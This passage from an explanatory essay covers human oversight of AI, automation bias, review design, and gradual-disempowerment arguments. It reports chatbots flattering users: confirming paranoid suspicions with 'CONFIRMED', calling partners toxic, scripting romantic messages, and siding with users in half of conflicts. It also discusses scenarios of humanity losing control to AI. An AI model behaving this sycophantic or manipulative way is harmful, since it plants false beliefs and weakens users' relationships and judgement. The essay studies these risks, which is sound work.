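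Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes as long as doing the job without AI, and then the person still has to consider the advice. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

The method of working alone first and then consulting the AI looks more promising when the task is to make a list. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) considers engineers who must identify every way a robot caring for elderly people could hurt someone. An engineer who starts from an AI's list will spend much of her time checking its entries, and may never think of hazards it left out, such as a resident with dementia who doesn't understand a warning light. If she writes her own list first and then asks the AI for gaps, she can add its ideas to hers without having to choose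 between them. Siddique assumes rather than measures how strongly an AI's list narrows people's thinking, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Explanations, uncertainty and friction

An explanation meant to help people judge a machine's answer can make them trust a wrong answer more. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and never examine it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An AI that finds an error in a contract can help by quoting the faulty clause, which a lawyer can read much faster than the whole contract. If it only describes why the contract seems risky, she has no quick way to check the answer.

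In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from AI made no significant difference. In their 2026 review, they found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The newer result may be due to better explanations from language models, or to more tasks where an explanation is easy to check.

Good explanations may also slow the work down. Bainbridge argued that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. A company that wants an agent to finish a 60-step task in ten seconds can't also expect someone to understand each step.

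Showing people how confident the AI is takes less time, but there is little evidence that it works. In the 2024 review, displaying an AI's confidence had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. In Buçinca's experiment, people who saw a message whenever the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation. A confidence figure is also useless if it doesn't match how often the AI is right.

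Another approach adds friction, an obstacle that slows people down at an important point. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. People accepted fewer faulty drafts after the questions about assumptions than after the what-if questions, although participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, and one analysis that adjusted for differences between participants suggested that the questions about assumptions made people less accurate. The study is weak evidence for friction, and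 it suggests that users' preferences are not a reliable guide to which design works better.

Requests for human approval probably work best when they are rare. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents work freely within set limits and ask for explicit confirmation before consequential steps. They also suggest letting a person review related changes together, after an automatic check has removed problems that don't need human judgement. An agent that asks once before deleting a customer database will annoy its user much less than one that asks before every search, and the user is more likely to read the request.

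### Splitting cases between person and machine

People and machines can also each do different parts of a task. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations that split tasks this way did better, but the review can't show that the split caused the improvement. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance.

Splitting the claims between the software and the clerk could reduce errors. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 claims with the lowest confidence scores. If the clerk reviews only those 200, she fixes 16 errors and introduces about five, so the total falls from 50 to about 39. If she reviewed all 1,000, it would rise to about 58. At the same pace, reviewing 200 claims also takes a fifth of the time, so she can use the time saved to read each one properly.

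The Swedish mammography trial split cases in much this way, using software to decide how many radiologists read each scan. Splitting cases saves labour, unlike the other remedies, so employers have a reason to adopt it.

Letting a machine decide the cases it predicts with high confidence, and people the rest, has two drawbacks. A high-confidence prediction can be wrong, and then nobody looks at the case. People also get only the hard cases. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. A junior clerk who has never decided a simple claim will be badly prepared for a complicated one. Sending people a random sample of the easy cases would help with both problems and take a modest amount of time.

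### Practice, time and the authority to refuse

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want people to do their underlying work regularly without AI. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies leave it unclear how quickly experienced doctors lose skill, and neither tested scheduled practice as a remedy. If the AI is better at finding growths, doctors who practise without it on current patients will miss some that it would have caught. Radiologists can avoid this by practising on old scans whose outcomes are known, which takes time but puts no patient at risk.

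Organizations could combine practice with a test of whether oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether reviewers catch them. An employer could use the results to estimate *d*, the share of errors its reviewers correct. Rechecking a sample of the decisions that reviewers changed would help it estimate *w*. With both figures, the employer could work out whether human review reduces errors.

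Bainbridge, however, thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting only a few errors and telling reviewers about each one afterwards might avoid this. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to decide whom to dismiss, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, which would raise *w*.

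Reviewers need enough time to use their skill. In *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a news item from his university, Green says that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A clerk with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which may be enough to read a score but not a file. But in the experiments with pathologists and puzzles, time limits did not make people follow wrong advice more often.

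Authority matters because rejecting a machine's output can be risky for the worker. A clerk who wrongly overrules the software is responsible for the mistake, whereas if she follows it when it is wrong, she has done what everyone does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding careful review, dropping targets for the number of cases, and ensuring that reviewers don't profit from what they approve. These recommendations make sense, but there is much less experimental evidence about authority and incentives than about what appears on the screen, perhaps because researchers can change a screen more easily than a workplace.

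### Will competition wear control away?

Mitchell and colleagues believe that developers and employers can design work so that people keep real control, but they don't expect any single remedy to be enough. Some of their proposals, such as breaks, rotating staff and planted errors, are useful because they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. The results on dialogue also support the view that work can be designed this way, since people improved even with an AI that was worse than they were.

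Even if all these designs would work, a pessimist can doubt that anyone will keep them. Siddique describes how pressure to abandon them might build. Managers see an AI draft a safety analysis in minutes, and some vendors promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent. Managers then allow less time for the whole analysis, so engineers have to rely more on the AI's draft. If nothing goes wrong for a year, the shorter schedule becomes normal. A competitor that still gives its engineers three weeks has higher costs, and customers can't see what they are getting for the money.

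Users may push in the same direction. In the experiment with meals, when the AI was wrong, people did worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A company that sells an agent with more confirmation requests than its rivals could lose customers, even if its agent is safer.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the suggestion that users will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The comparison with search is indeed weak, but the second argument is less convincing. Better agents may be harder to oversee, but they may also make fewer mistakes, and whether people end up worse off depends on both.

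The pessimists are probably right about remedies that only add time, such as having people decide before they see the prediction, practise without the machine, or check each other's decisions. An employer bears the cost of these every day and may never notice the errors they prevent. But competition also favours designs that save labour, and splitting cases by risk can save labour while leaving people in charge of the cases where they help most. A legal duty to use the slower remedies would help, because every competitor would bear the same cost. The law would need to require evidence that reviewers catch errors, as Green proposes, because otherwise the cheapest way to comply would be to hire someone to approve predictions without checking them.

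## Does everyday reliance on AI add up to a loss of control?

Employers can test whether their reviewers still catch an AI's mistakes, but nobody tests people who ask a chatbot for personal advice, such as whether to leave a spouse. Until recently, most evidence about these conversations was anecdotal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

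Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in its chatbot looking safe. The other two had helped write the best-known argument that humanity could gradually lose control to AI, so they may have been more inclined to find harm.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might leave her with the right facts but press her into putting economic needs before the environment, which isn't what she really values. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest but, short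 of time, ask the AI to write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

This definition doesn't depend on how much power a person has. A prisoner is empowered in this sense if he understands his position and acts on his values, whereas a millionaire who has been deceived is not empowered, despite being rich. A borrower whose loan application is rejected by an algorithm isn't situationally disempowered if she knows what happened and still acts on her values. Losing a skill isn't disempowering either, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values.

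Chat records rarely show what a person truly values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to drugs and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether this harms the patient depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, someone who asks Claude whether her sister behaved badly could end up adopting Claude's values in place of her own, but she may get the answer she would have reached anyway.

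### How often does it happen?

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user saying they regretted taking Claude's advice.

| What the rating model found | Share of conversations |
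|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for value judgements that are not the user's own | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential for actions against the user's values | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
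| Signs that a user had adopted value judgements not their own | None found |

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, as did about 5 percent of those about health. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use, the share was below 1 percent.

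The false beliefs usually began with the user. A user suspected that colleagues or the government were spying on them, Claude agreed emphatically, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user came back with more evidence. In other conversations, Claude declared a user's partner toxic or narcissistic, or wrote complete romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent such messages regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still held them.

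These rates are rough. If the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which isn't precise enough to rule out that error rate. But the study could also have missed harm, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

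It is also unclear how much of the harm Claude caused. A man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him may have believed it before he opened the chatbot, and he could have found people online to agree with him. Sharma and colleagues did not compare Claude's advice with advice from friends, forums or fortune tellers.

Even a low rate can affect many people. At the rate in the study, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. This assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, but Sharma and colleagues expect them to differ.

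### Is it becoming more common?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent.

People were talking to Claude more about personal matters by then, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates also went up within those subjects. Anthropic released new models in May, but a change in the model alone should have had an immediate effect, and the increase took several months. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain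 about bad code, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample even if nothing else has changed.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they had actually adopted false beliefs, but not when they showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many had noticed the result and regretted it.

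These ratings matter because developers often build a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly, and train the chatbot to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. When they generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest, the share of disempowering answers barely changed. So using this preference model did not favour such answers as strongly as the users' ratings might suggest, but it did little to reduce them.

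### Flattery and dependence

The best evidence about the effects of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, comes from experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measures how common it is. The researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer of every chosen post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. An adviser with independent judgement would sometimes disagree with the forum, but probably not half the time.

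Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some had a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and others had one that disapproved. Afterwards, people with the flattering chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. In an exploratory analysis of the messages that participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

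Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who were told a human had, but flattery influenced both groups about equally.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore have come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so a person who became more confident was not necessarily mistaken.

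The paper's evidence for the "dependence" in its title is limited to what people reported. They rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and said they were about 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions, but Cheng and colleagues did not observe whether anyone returned or came to need it. Still, people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to mend their relationships. Robert Atkinson's argument that a company whose system fails to improve lives will find no buyers therefore looks weak here. Many people could be exposed to this, since the paper cites surveys in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice and nearly a third of teenagers had turned to AI instead of people for serious conversations.

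### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any chatbot misleading them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

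Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do the new work as well. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will then be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and countries will face similar pressure over their armies and bureaucracies. Individuals may prefer an AI companion because it is more patient than their friends. Companies and students will also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over, which will make people easier to replace.

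Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to citizens because they don't rely on their taxes. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies might be in the same position. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

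People might not notice a loss of control at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose a small country has a total income of $100 billion, of which people receive $60 billion. If AI raises the total to $1,000 billion and people's income to $120 billion, they are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 60 to 12 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. This could happen if AI-run businesses, now with most of the money, outbid people for land and energy.

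Using one institution to correct another may not solve the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did. In this account, people lose influence without any AI plotting against them or anyone deciding to give it up.

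### Which parts have already happened?

| Step in the argument | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Some historical support, but there are other reasons too |
| AI can replace people in important work | True of some tasks, such as proving theorems and reading part of the workload of mammograms |
| Competition rewards replacing people | A clear incentive where AI is cheaper or better, though not in every task |
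| People lose influence over institutions as a result | Forecast |
| Losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another | Forecast, based partly on past lobbying and propaganda |
| The loss becomes permanent | Forecast |

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people who are less needed will have less influence, which isn't certain. Retired people do little paid work but have a great deal of political power in many democracies because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, although it became one long before it found the oil. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and police, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet had a government that needs almost none of its people, so the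 effect on their influence is unknown.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way everyday chatbot use could lead to the larger loss of control. Before AI competes with people directly, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If AI users do more work but let AI's values replace their own, important work will gradually stop reflecting what people value. Their own figures give this little support so far. Potential disempowerment was rare in software development, where competition is strong, and most common in relationships, where a person gains no obvious competitive advantage from a chatbot's script.

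People can lose influence over institutions without making bad personal decisions. An accountant might use a chatbot sensibly, always checking its answers, and still lose her bargaining power when her employer no longer needs accountants.

### Haven't people always delegated?

Patients delegate to surgeons, shareholders to managers and voters to politicians, and few people would call this a loss of control over civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people who delegate normally keep ways to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Shareholders who can sack a manager have delegated a lot without losing control in this sense.

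*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even if it doesn't directly control AI. A homeowner can't direct a power station, for instance, but can reliably turn on the lights.

Both points are good, but they leave open how long people could keep a realistic way to stop relying on AI. A hospital that has used AI for 30 years may have the legal right to switch it off but no doctors who can work without it. The homeowner has a similar problem if the power company stops caring about its customers, because it matters why the company keeps the lights on and whether anything would make it restore power if they went out.

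### Can owners, voters and laws still direct AI?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical online essay, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some will still own capital and earn a large income from it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns legal liability for AI agents, adds that governments can tax the assets of AI-run companies and give the money to people who lose their jobs. People will also still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

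This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it is less comforting for most individuals. By the essay's own account, only a small fraction of humans will own the capital. Everyone else would depend on taxes and votes, and even the owners would need a government willing to enforce their property rights. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but she couldn't if no one needed her work. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that wealth may not preserve power when the economy changes quickly. English landowners, for example, were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

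*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states the doubt about institutions more formally. It treats humans and AI as two parties that both want resources, and asks when institutions can guarantee humans the share they need. In its model, they can do so only while

*D* + *C* > *S*

where *D* measures how much the AI depends on humans, *C* is what a conflict would cost the AI, and *S* is the share humans need, all on the same scale. Suppose humans need 10 percent of all resources, the AI would lose 4 percent by doing without them, and a conflict would cost it 8 percent. Humans are safe because 12 is more than 10. If the AI learns to do everything humans do for it, *D* falls to zero and the remaining 8 percent is no longer enough. Someone has to keep the cost of conflict high, so the model moves the problem to whoever enforces the rules.

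The model assumes that AI wants the resources humans have. If AI systems just do what their owners or governments ask, the inequality is little help in predicting what will happen, and what those owners and governments want matters more.

### Would people notice and push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. In his view, they describe many feedback loops that would worsen the loss of control and none that would slow it. History suggests that people resist. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organizing than the Luddites were. He also doubts that the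 same process would occur everywhere, since the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice, but they doubt that noticing would be enough. Countries that limit AI could fall behind those that don't, and governments with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. The example of the machine-breakers also weakens the objection because, as Jedlička acknowledges, their direct impact was often short-lived. His argument gives more reason to expect a turbulent future than to expect that people will keep control. He imagines a society split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside, and either group could win.

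In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 55 percent wanted more control. Among AI experts, 57 percent wanted more. The survey is fairly old, and people can misjudge how much control they have, as the writers who used the biased autocomplete tool did. But the answers count against the idea that people will gradually come to depend on AI without minding, and dissatisfied voters can demand new laws.

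The argument about gradual disempowerment has also begun to reach a mass audience, through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026). Jedlička stresses that people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it does, and that their response can change the result. If the warning leads them to keep human officials, judges and soldiers despite some disadvantages, it may prevent the predicted outcome. It would then be hard to tell whether the warning had worked or had been wrong from the start, as with a student who graduates after a dropout warning.
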